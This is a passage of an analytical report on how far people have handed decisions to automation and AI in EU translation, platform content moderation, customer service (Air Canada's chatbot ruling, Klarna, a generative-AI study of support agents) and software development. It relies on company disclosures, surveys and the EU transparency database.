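The department's workforce has shrunk, although its output hasn't fallen. The older figures in the table come from *Will AI topple the European Tower of Babel* (2023), published by the think tank CEPA, and the recent ones come from the Commission.

| Year | Department staff | Pages from the department | Pages from eTranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 2,450 | 2 million | not yet launched |
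| 2022 | about 2,000 | 2.5 million | 176 million |
| 2024 | 1,944 | 2.34 million | 764 million |
| 2025 | 1,895 | 2.50 million | 890 million |

CEPA describes the first two staff figures as permanent translators, but they seem to include all of the department's permanent staff. A Politico article quoted by CafeTran Trainer (2023) in *Who killed the EU's translators?* gives the same numbers for permanent staff. Euronews (2017) reported around 1,500 translators. In 2025, 68% of the staff, or about 1,290 people, were language experts, a category that includes terminologists and language technology specialists as well as translators.

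On these figures, the department lost about 23% of its staff over twelve years, gradually and largely by hiring less. The Commission recruited 112 translators in 2013 and 59 in 2022. People made these decisions, and translators contested them. In reply to a petition against further staff cuts, Hahn (2020), a member of the Commission, agreed that the department needed highly skilled staff but defended the search for "synergies and efficiencies", and the cuts continued.

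Pages per member of staff rose from about 820 in 2013 to 1,320 in 2025. It would be easy to credit machine translation with all of this, but the department also sends work to outside contractors. Between 2024 and 2025 the contractors' share of its pages rose from 30% to 36%. Removing their pages gives the in-house output per member of staff:

2024: 0.70 × 2,344,323 / 1,944 = 844

2025: 0.64 × 2,499,000 / 1,895 = 844

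Outsourcing accounted for all of that year's apparent productivity gain. Machine translation may well have helped over the longer period, but the 2013 totals do not separate contractors' pages from the rest. In-house staff also check the quality of contractors' translations, so they presumably spend more of their time on review as outsourcing grows.

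## Content moderation on large platforms

Content moderation is deciding which posts, videos, comments and accounts break a platform's rules or the law, and what to do about them. EU law requires large platforms to record the use of automation in each moderation decision, which should make delegation much easier to measure here than in translation, but platforms interpret the requirement differently. Some of the most quoted figures also cover only how a platform found a post, not whether a person or software decided to remove it.

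### From upload to appeal

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how the company detects posts that may break Facebook's rules. Programs check whether an account is posting suspiciously fast, and whether a post's picture or text matches material Meta has already banned. A machine learning system also estimates how likely the post is to break a rule.

If the software's confidence that a post breaks the rules is high enough, it removes the post or shows it to fewer people without human review. At lower confidence, it can put the post in a queue for a human reviewer, with severe or fast-spreading posts near the front. Otherwise it leaves the post up, which is also a decision but isn't included in counts of removals.

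A reviewer who removes a post also records which rule it broke. Meta trains its software on those records, so reviewers influence many later decisions they never see, and one mistake can spread. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which hears selected appeals against Meta's decisions, examined the bank of banned images that Meta's matching software uses. The Verge reported that a single bad decision could keep an image banned indefinitely, even if reviewers later disagreed.

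If Facebook removes a post, the user who wrote it can ask for another review, and EU law forbids platforms to decide these complaints by automation alone. If the review upholds the removal, the user may be able to take the case to the Oversight Board or an independent dispute body.

### Detection shares and decision shares

YouTube removed 9.46 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2024, and automated systems were the first to flag 96.5% of them, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. That percentage measures only detection. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) says that after a machine detects a video, moderators "may review the content to confirm the decision", but Google's detection figures do not show how often they do.

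Google gives a clearer figure for notices of allegedly illegal content, which are a small part of YouTube's moderation work. In the first half of 2025, people and organisations in the EU sent YouTube about 742,000 of these notices, mostly about copyright. Machines processed 30% of them with no human involvement. Facebook had people review all such notices except duplicates, for which it repeated the original decision.

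Facebook also reports that it removed 23.8 million posts and similar items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them by automation. Spam made up almost half of the total, and 99% of it was removed automatically. Without spam, the automated share was 66%. For violence and incitement it was only 11%, so people still made most of the decisions in a category where wrongly removing a post or wrongly leaving it up can have serious consequences.

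TikTok's figures are the closest to a true decision share. The platform removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and 94.1% of those removals involved no human review, according to Social Media Today. The share was 93.8% in the previous half-year.

X is the hardest of the large platforms to assess. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared what eight social media platforms reported for the second half of 2025 with what they sent to the EU's central database. X labelled nearly all its decisions in the database as involving no automation, which the researchers do not find believable.

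| Platform, EU only | Period | Machine share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | January–June 2025 | 81% | Removals of posts by automation |
| TikTok | January–June 2026 | 94% | Removals without human review |
| YouTube | January–June 2025 | 99% | Actions on content that machines detected |
| X | July–December 2025 | Almost 0% | Decisions that X labelled as automated |

YouTube has the highest percentage in the table, but it may decide a smaller share of cases by machine than TikTok does, so these percentages shouldn't be used to rank the platforms.

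### The EU's database of decisions

The DSA Transparency Database should solve this problem, because platforms must send it a record of each decision that restricts a user's content or account. Each record has separate fields for how the platform detected the content and how it reached the decision. The platform labels the decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated. Taken at face value, "fully" means that no person took part in the decision, and "not" means that no automation was used. "Partially" covers everything in between, whether a moderator considered a machine's recommendation for ten minutes or approved it in a second.

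Platforms do not use these labels consistently. Trujillo and colleagues analysed all 630 million records that the eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, although Meta's own reports describe extensive automated moderation. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions as partially automated and the content as found by people, but reported elsewhere that machines alone handled a very high share. Nearly all the decisions that X labelled manual came on the day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

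Many decisions are also missing from the database. YouTube reported about 30 million actions against users' content for breaking its own rules, but the database held 170,000 of them. X reported 20.9 million such actions and submitted none of them. Records can also arrive late, with a median delay of 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X.

These problems affect any overall figure. Facebook sent 184 million of the 630 million records. If 80% of those decisions were really fully automated, correcting the labels would raise the eight platforms' combined fully automated share by 23 percentage points. In addition, much of the 42% share for the whole database in mid-2026 may have little to do with speech. Google Shopping alone took 2.6 billion actions in the first half of 2025, many of them against product listings. *Trading nuance for scale*, an earlier study of 439 million records, concluded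 that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. That may well be true, but the study had to rely on the platforms' own labels.

Since July 2025 platforms have also had to report how accurate their automated systems are, using standard templates. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall, the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches, of 52%. Both figures can be true because most posts are harmless. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a system that never removes anything is right 99.9% of the time. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' content, which is very hard to reconcile with machines detecting 99% of the content it acts on. One guess is that YouTube counted only the violations that machines handled entirely alone, in which case its decision share would be tiny.

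### YouTube in the spring of 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic provided something close to an experiment. In March 2020 platforms sent their reviewers home, and YouTube let machines remove more videos without human review. YouTube said it had to choose between leaving up more harmful videos and removing more harmless ones, and that it chose the latter.

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, more than in any previous quarter (The Verge, *YouTube took down more videos than ever last quarter*). It had removed just under 9 million in the same quarter a year earlier (ANI, *YouTube removes more than 11.4 million videos in second quarter of 2020*, 2020).

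The effect on appeals was much larger. In the last quarter of 2019, users made 109,000 appeals and YouTube reinstated 22% of the videos, according to the video news site Tubefilter. These numbers are approximate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube later found errors in its counts of appeals and reinstatements. In the spring of 2020, users appealed about 320,000 removals and YouTube reinstated about half. That September, YouTube told the Financial Times that it was bringing back human reviewers.

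According to Google's *Appeals*, users appealed 369,398 of YouTube's 9.1 million video removals in one quarter of 2024, and YouTube reinstated 46,372 videos, or 13% of those appealed. Users appealed more often than in 2020 but won far less often. Reinstated videos fell from about 1.4% of removals in the spring of 2020 to 0.5% in the 2024 quarter.

The detection share would not have shown this. Automated systems flagged 10.85 million of the 11.4 million videos, or 95%, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *YouTube removes record number of videos*. The share was slightly higher at the end of 2024, when reviewers were back at work.

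The episode is good evidence that removing human review increased errors, at least with the software of 2020. It cannot show how much of the increase came from the missing reviewers, because YouTube also chose to remove videos on weaker evidence, and people may have uploaded different videos during lockdown. The more important fact for decision authority is that YouTube could reverse the change within months because it still had trained reviewers to bring back.

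### Meta narrows automated enforcement, then expands it

In January 2025 Meta also chose to rely less on automated moderation. It said it would stop using automated systems to look for every kind of violation and focus them on serious ones such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, blamed the broader scanning for too many mistakes and too much censorship, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

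Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved by the first quarter of the year, and later said they had fallen by more than 75% by the second quarter. Social Media Today pointed out that a company removing much less content will wrongly remove less even if its judgement has not improved.

Enforcement precision, the percentage of removals that were correct, largely avoids this problem. Meta put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. By mid-2026 the averages were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). But Meta first published global precision for the third quarter of 2025, so outsiders cannot compare it with the period before the change.

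Meta prefers to say that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Because it removes so little of what people post, almost a tenth of its removals could still be wrong. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted more than 36 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

Fourteen months after narrowing automated enforcement, Meta announced plans in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to move gradually to "AI-first enforcement" wherever more advanced AI systems consistently outperform existing methods in tests. In early trials, one system found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta chose which results to publish and has not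 released the test data. Still, the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. Hiring reviewers for all the languages now covered would be hard.

Language models had already begun to do reviewers' work in 2025. Meta used them to take posts out of the review queue when it was confident that they broke no rule, which left moderators more time for likely violations. Taking a post out of the queue is a decision to leave it up. Because that decision restricts nobody, it is not recorded in the EU database or counted in the published automation shares.

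### Fewer moderators

TikTok's disclosures give the clearest evidence of displacement. The company had 6,354 people moderating content for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*) and 5,807 that December (Mobile Marketing Reads, *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*). The number had fallen to 3,674 by the second half of 2025, then rose to 3,738 in the first half of 2026. Over the two years it fell by 41%, while TikTok's EU audience kept growing.

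It is unclear from the headcount whether TikTok dismissed these people, let their contracts lapse or moved the work outside its reported figures. If the remaining moderators handled 5.9% of the 104 million removals, each would have removed about 1,640 posts in six months, or 13 per working day. They presumably spend most of their time on posts that they leave up, on appeals and on checking the automated systems.

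Meta relies heavily on outside companies for moderation and is reducing that reliance as the new AI systems take over, according to a summary on the news site daily.dev. In 2025, Meta put its safety and security workforce at around 40,000, a figure that includes many people who are not moderators. Without a regular count of contractors, people outside Meta cannot tell how many have lost their jobs.

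TikTok's worldwide figures suggest a sudden further shift towards automation. According to IT-Online, automation accounted for 87% of the 175 million videos TikTok removed in the last quarter of 2025 and 97% of the 184 million it removed in the first quarter of 2026. Removals that depended on people therefore fell from about 23 million to 6 million. The automated share in the EU barely changed over the same period, so either the shift happened elsewhere or TikTok changed how it counts.

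In both quarters, TikTok later reinstated 4.8% of the videos it had removed. In April 2026 TikTok (2026) cited a figure of under 5% as evidence of accuracy. On this measure the machines did no worse than the people they replaced, but the rate would also stay flat if users were no more likely to appeal a machine's mistake than a person's.

### What reversals on appeal measure

Between the start of the EU's appeal rules and early 2026, users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. The share of all moderation decisions that were wrong may be different, because most people never appeal, and they are more likely to do so when they think they have a case.

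Google Shopping is an extreme example of how accurate figures can support both advocates and critics of automation. In the first half of 2025, merchants appealed fewer than 0.07% of its automated actions. Of the appeals that Google closed, 71% succeeded, yet Google overturned fewer than 0.05% of all its actions.

Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025 vary considerably by type of content. The last two columns are approximate because some complaints concern removals from an earlier period.

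| Reason for removal | Removed by automation | Complaints per 100 removals | Complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4 | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18 | 16% |
| All removals | 81% | 9 | 35% |

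Complaints succeeded more often in the three categories where machines did nearly all the removals. Machines may make more mistakes, or their mistakes may be more obvious to a second reviewer. Reviewers can also judge whether a picture shows nudity more easily than whether a remark is bullying, and they may let the first decision stand when a remark is borderline.

Meta also publishes an overturn rate, the percentage of automated actions that it later reversed for any reason. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but for Facebook posts it was higher in every one of the EU's 24 official languages, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. The overall figure is probably lower because it includes other kinds of action, such as closing fake accounts, which machines do in huge numbers. Meta cautions that not every restored post was an error and that it does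 not restore every error.

Appeals against removals also miss harmful posts that a platform wrongly left up. People who had reported a post on Facebook complained 1.9 million times that it was still there, and Meta then removed content in about 10% of cases. People who appealed the removal of their own posts succeeded 35% of the time. In more than two-thirds of its decisions about hate speech, by contrast, the independent body Appeals Centre Europe found that platforms had failed to enforce their own rules, according to *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. It also overturned 52% of the removals it could review. Both samples include only disputes that someone chose to pursue.

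A random sample gives a better estimate of accuracy because it does not depend on who complains. Google had people check a random sample of contributions to Google Maps and found that its automated decisions were right 88% of the time, with an error range of 81% to 92%. If the other platforms published results from the same check for each type of content, outsiders could compare machines with human reviewers directly.

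### Who holds the authority

People at the platforms write the rules, set the confidence threshold above which a machine acts alone, and decide which tests a new system must pass. They can also change course, as YouTube did when it brought reviewers back in 2020 and Meta did when it cut back its automated scanning in 2025. The machines' behaviour changed as intended both times, so at the level of company policy people have real as well as formal authority.

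However, that authority belongs to a small number of executives and specialists. Individual moderators used to decide cases, but at TikTok they now decide about one in seventeen EU removals. Users have never had much say beyond the right to complain.

Meta promises that people will keep the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 97% of them automatically. Users complained 3.8 million times, or about 21,000 times a day, and Meta restored about 860,000 accounts. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each complaint and worked six hours a day could handle 72, so about 290 reviewers working each day could handle them all, which makes the promise practical. The published figures do not show whether reviewers get five minutes for each complaint or only a few seconds.

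People may also be giving up some of their ability to check AI moderation. Meta estimates how much harmful content remains on its platforms by labelling samples of what users see, and the result depends on who does the labelling. In late 2025 the amount of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta has begun using AI to help with this measurement. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples, any type of violation that the models all overlook will also be missing from the statistics.

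## Customer service

Companies automated parts of customer service decades ago, but phone menus and early chatbots could do little except sort callers and repeat prepared answers. Language models can hold a whole conversation, and some companies also let them act on customers' requests. Few companies have to publish how often they allow this, so there is less evidence than for trading or moderation, and most of it comes from company announcements, surveys of managers and a few studies of single firms.

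### From phone menu to refund

| System | What it does | Who decides the customer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Phone menu | Sends the caller to a recording or a queue | An agent, if the caller reaches one |
| Scripted chatbot | Matches a question to a prepared answer | The people who wrote the script |
| AI adviser | Suggests replies to an agent | The agent |
| AI that resolves cases | Talks to the customer, then changes a booking or pays a refund | The machine, within limits that people set |

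The decision passes from a person to a machine in the last row, where the software can cancel a fee or pay a refund without a person's approval. People usually still limit how much it can give away. If a company lets its software refund up to $50 and sends larger claims to a human agent, the software might settle nearly all the claims but only a small share of the money in dispute.

Simpler systems can also settle cases. If a phone menu offers no way to reach a person, a customer's dispute ends when they give up. *If GenAI provides support, customers want access to a human* (Davison, 2026) reports a survey of 3,566 customers by Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives. Half said that generative AI made dealing with companies easier, but 87% said being able to reach a human was still essential. Some laws now give customers this right.

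A chatbot may cost its owner money even if it can only answer questions. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

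In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers need not check one part of the site against another. He found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had carelessly given false information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The damages were $650.88, the difference between the price of the tickets and the bereavement fares.

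Air Canada had to pay what its chatbot had led Moffatt to expect, although nobody at the airline had given the chatbot power to change the refund policy. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts need not follow it, and it did not treat the chatbot's answer as a contract. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the result did not depend on whether the chatbot used a language model.

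This kind of liability gives companies a reason to check their chatbots, though perhaps not a strong one, because few customers will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. Air Canada's staff could correct the chatbot once they knew about the error. A year before the ruling, they admitted that its words were misleading and made a note to update it.

### AI that advises agents

The best evidence on AI advisers comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 agents who provided technical support by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines and answered questions from small business owners in the United States. The tool used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT, to suggest replies and link to technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore.

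The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Agents first had to attend a three-hour training session, and only two trainers ran the sessions, so members of the same team got access at different times. In the average team, 5% of agents had the tool in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors could therefore compare how agents' work changed after they got access with how it changed over the same months for agents still waiting.

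Agents with the tool resolved 0.30 more cases per hour, a 15% gain over the earlier average of 1.97. A cruder comparison gives 24%, partly because the agents who got access were already better than those who never did. A pilot with about 50 agents, half of them randomly chosen to get the tool, gave similar results, but the researchers had no data on its control group, so they compared the pilot users with everyone else.

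Novices gained much more than the average agent. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more cases per hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. This is probably because the tool passed on the methods of the best agents, whose chats its developers had given extra weight in training. Agents also seem to have learned from the tool. When it failed for a few hours, those who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

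The best agents, however, solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems once they had the tool, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt top agents' work. On average, chats there became shorter and customers gave higher ratings, but the researchers detected no reduction in how often customers had to try again.

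At the American company, agents had real as well as formal authority, at least at first. They followed only 38% of the tool's suggestions on average. But they relied on it more over time. The agents who had used it least followed fewer than 20% of its suggestions in the first month, but raised that rate by more than half by the fifth. The best agents increased their use as quickly as everyone else, even though the quality of their work had slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some may have relied on the tool too much, because taking an adequate suggestion is easier than writing a better reply.

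Pay may have encouraged this. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of an agent's income, and agents earned them by meeting targets such as chats per hour. An agent paid this way, like a post-editor paid by the word, loses time and possibly money by improving on the machine's output. The company loses later too, because the best agents' chats are used to train future versions, which will have less to learn if those agents increasingly copy the machine. The researchers found no sign of this decline, but they followed the agents for only months.

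They did not measure the effect on employment. If agents resolve 15.2% more cases per hour and the number of cases stays the same, the company needs fewer hours of work:

1 / 1.152 = 0.87

That would be a 13% reduction. As with bank tellers, the company might instead handle more cases with the same staff, or hire more novices because they become useful sooner.

### Klarna's two-thirds

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, went further and let AI talk to customers directly. In February 2024, a month after launching an assistant based on OpenAI's technology, Klarna announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant's apparent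 success had already led Klarna to favour engineers over other applicants when hiring.

Klarna's figure of 700 agents is hard to reconcile with the number of conversations. If each of the 2.3 million conversations had saved 11 minutes of an agent's time, the total would have been about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for some 2,600 people, and Klarna's figure is about a quarter of that. Its agents may have handled several chats at once, or the 11 minutes may have included waiting. Many of the conversations may also have been simple enough for an agent to handle much faster, in which case two-thirds of the chats made up well under two-thirds of the work.

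That August, Klarna said it had cut hundreds of jobs and expected to cut more as AI took over customer queries, according to Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024). In May 2025, it began hiring people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said customers should always be able to speak to a human, and described the new workforce as an "Uber type" arrangement. Customer Experience Dive (2025), a trade publication, reported the return to human representatives and quoted Kate Leggett of Forrester, another consultancy, who called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment".

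Klarna did not reverse its automation when it returned to hiring in May. That month, a spokesperson said that the assistant had handled two-thirds of all enquiries since its launch, the same share as in its first month. This is an average over more than a year, so the share in May itself may have been somewhat lower. But in November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year. Klarna's customer numbers were also growing fast, so the increase does not show that the assistant was handling a larger share of chats, but it does make a large transfer of work back to people unlikely. Klarna could hire agents for the third of enquiries that the assistant had never handled and leave the rest to the assistant.

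Part of the change was real, because customers who can always ask for a human can refuse the machine's answer. This gives them some decision authority even if few of them use it, though it would hardly affect the machine share.

Klarna and its critics also disagreed about quality. Leggett said that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle complicated questions. Klarna said that satisfaction had not fallen and that customers rated the assistant as highly as human agents. Both may be right, because the assistant gets many simple, repetitive questions while the harder cases go to people. The equal ratings therefore do not show that the assistant could handle the harder cases. This division of work may also partly explain why resolution time fell from 11 minutes to two.

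The financial effect is also smaller than the announcements imply. Siemiatkowski said the assistant had saved $60 million, but Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025. The number of active customers grew by 32% over that year, so the cost per customer fell by about 10%.

In early 2026 Klarna reported that its total headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022. That figure covers all staff and starts more than a year before the assistant's launch, so it doesn't measure how many agents the assistant displaced. By the third quarter of 2026 the company had 122 million active customers, 7% more than a year before, according to Klarna (2026). Klarna doesn't seem to have published a newer figure for the assistant's share of enquiries, so nobody outside the company can say whether it is still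 about two-thirds.

Klarna is still extending what its AI can do. On 17 November 2026 it gave a small group of users a new assistant that helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*. If the assistant can complete a return without anyone's approval, it belongs in the last row of the table above.

### What managers report

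Most companies have been more cautious than Klarna. In the autumn of 2025, Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders worldwide. Only 20% had reduced their number of agents because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and were serving more customers, according to Gartner's *Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025). Gartner's *85% of Service and Support Leaders are Expanding Human Agent Responsibilities* (2026), apparently based on the same survey, adds that 31% had made AI-driven layoffs or planned to by the end of March 2027.

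The 31% includes planned layoffs, so it does not mean that layoffs rose by half after the first announcement. It also covers only layoffs, whereas 63% of the leaders were reducing headcount by not replacing people who left. It is unclear how the 63% fits with the 20%. Some of those leaders may also have been describing plans, or may not have thought AI was the reason.

Managers expected much larger changes than they had made. More than 80% of organisations in the autumn survey expected to reduce their number of agents, according to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025). *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of the 275 leaders Gartner surveyed the following July and August had made cuts because of AI. With samples of this size, the difference between 20% and 21% is too small to show a change.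 The expected cuts had not happened, but the cuts to bank teller jobs forecast in the 1990s also did not happen for more than a decade.

Where companies did cut, they removed an average of 16.7% of their agents over 18 months. If all the companies were the same size and the others changed nothing, the overall reduction would be 3.5%:

0.21 × 0.167 = 0.035

Disappointing returns may be one reason for the small number. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI ROI falls short for customer service* that only 4% of the organisations had achieved the return they expected from AI. This matters for the gradual disempowerment argument, in which companies that delegate more outcompete those that hold back. But a return below expectations can still be good, and executives were pressing 91% of the leaders in the autumn 2025 survey to implement AI.

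Gartner also publishes forecasts, which are its analysts' opinions, not survey results. In December 2025 it predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting major AI-driven job cuts would abandon those plans. In February 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire by 2027, for similar work under different job titles. In October 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029, across all kinds of work, companies would rehire 30% of the employees they had dismissed and replaced with AI.

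One of the rehiring forecasts counts companies and the other counts employees. A company that dismisses 200 agents and takes back five has rehired, so half of companies could rehire while few people get their jobs back. In the 2026 survey, 7% of leaders said their organisations had rehired after earlier cuts, and in answer to another question, 11% said they planned to. If the 7% all belonged to the 21% that had cut jobs because of AI, a third of those companies had already rehired. Gartner's forecast about companies could then come true, but it still wouldn't be a good measure of how many jobs survive.

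### Jobs that the surveys miss

Gartner's surveys count companies, and layoffs are a poor guide to displacement in customer service because so many agents leave anyway. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave every year, which is about 90% of the workforce over 18 months. A company could therefore make the average cut of 16.7% without dismissing anyone, by leaving fewer than one in five vacancies unfilled. The loss would fall on people it would otherwise have hired, as with many of the missing translator jobs. In the 2026 survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and only 20% used forced reductions.

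Official employment figures could show such losses, but only if they come from the countries where the agents work. In the study of support agents, 89% worked outside the United States while serving American customers. If the software company had replaced them, American employment statistics would have shown almost none of the losses. Many Western companies send this work to the Philippines and India, so payroll records there would be a better sentinel for displacement than American statistics or a survey of managers. The records would also need to cover outsourcing firms, which employed some of the agents in the study, because a company that ends its contract with a call centre in Manila can truthfully report that it has laid off none of its own staff.

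## What the early sectors predicted about the rest of the economy

The early sectors suggest four predictions about other kinds of work: machines will do most of it, pay will fall before the number of jobs does, entry-level jobs will disappear first, and the people who remain will check the work instead of doing it. Nobody seems to have published these predictions in advance with deadlines. Anyone scoring them now has to choose the deadlines while knowing much of what happened, so the scores are less trustworthy than the score of a forecast like Hinton's.

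### Predictions that can fail

Programs probably took part in most American stock trades by about 2010. If a high machine share in one sector spreads to others within ten years, machines should have been doing most of the work in most other sectors by 2020. A more generous version of this prediction starts the ten years in early 2024, when Klarna's assistant was handling two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and ends them in 2034.

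The prediction about pay comes from translation, where relative pay began to fall about ten years before the number of jobs did. It fails if jobs disappear while pay keeps up with pay in other occupations. The prediction about entry-level work fails if older workers in the same occupations lose jobs just as fast. The prediction about checking fails if people keep doing the work themselves or stop looking at what the machine produces.

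| Prediction | Software development | Rest of the economy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do most of the work by 2020 | Not borne out | Not borne out |
| Machines do most of the work by 2034 | Too early to tell, but already true at Google | Too early to tell |
| Pay falls before headcount | Too early to tell | Not borne out |
| Entry-level work goes first | Borne out | Borne out in American payrolls, cause disputed |
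| People move from doing to checking | Borne out at some large companies | Too early to tell |

### Who writes code and who steers it

Software development is a useful test because people still wrote most new code themselves when machines already dominated share trading. *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) reports Google's statement that AI generated 75% of its new production code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers approved all of it, but the percentage does not show how often they rejected or rewrote the AI's code, which would be better evidence of who decides.

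The failure in Blake's title comes from a 2025 report by the security company Veracode, not from Google's code. The report found that AI-generated code passed security checks only 55% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the finding still gives engineers a good reason to read the code before they approve it.

Other companies describe a similar change. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites an announcement by Spotify that most of its developers now only need to review code. The headline of the news story it relies on refers only to Spotify's best developers. The paper also cites an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that nearly 75% of programming tasks could be automated. This estimate concerns what AI could do, so its similarity to Google's figure is a coincidence.

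In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Both can be true because an engineer who describes a feature in two sentences and lets AI write 500 lines has steered the change without writing any of its code.

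The 88% comes closer to measuring decision authority than anything the translation industry publishes, but it is still crude. It treats an engineer who typed two sentences the same as one who wrote half the code. It also gives every change equal weight, so the other 12% could be routine updates or something more important.

DeepMind also said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu was referring to AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. People can steer such work, so the interview does not contradict the 88%, but it is harder to reconcile with the October statement.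 Progress may have sped up within weeks, or the lab may have been trying to reassure one audience and impress another.

### Would trading or translation have predicted this?

Trading would have predicted the division of labour between people and AI fairly well. An engineer decides what to build and an AI writes the code, much as a fund manager decides what to sell and a program places the small orders. In both cases, counting lines of code or trades makes the person's part look small.

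Trading would have been little help in predicting when other work would be automated or how quickly. The automated share of Google's code passed 50% about fifteen years after programs came to dominate American share trading. It then rose 25 percentage points in roughly six months, whereas the algorithmic share of trading on India's stock exchange took eleven years to rise 16. Bond trading in the EU had once automated even faster than Google's code, so an observer could have found a precedent in trading for almost any pace of automation.

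Translation better predicted the effects on workers, because a developer who approves AI-written code does a job much like post-editing. Translation also lost jobs largely through reduced hiring, which resembles what has happened to young developers. But translation would have suggested that pay rates fall as checking replaces writing. Agencies pay post-editors by the word, while developers usually earn salaries, so developers don't immediately lose income when they spend time fixing AI-written code.

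In American payroll records, employment of young customer service representatives and young software developers declined together after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the decline in customer service gave no early warning of the one in software.

### How far AI has spread

In September 2023, 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, according to Tabarrok. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. When the Bureau later asked a broader question, 18% of firms reported using AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of workers employed at firms that use it is higher than the share of firms that use it.

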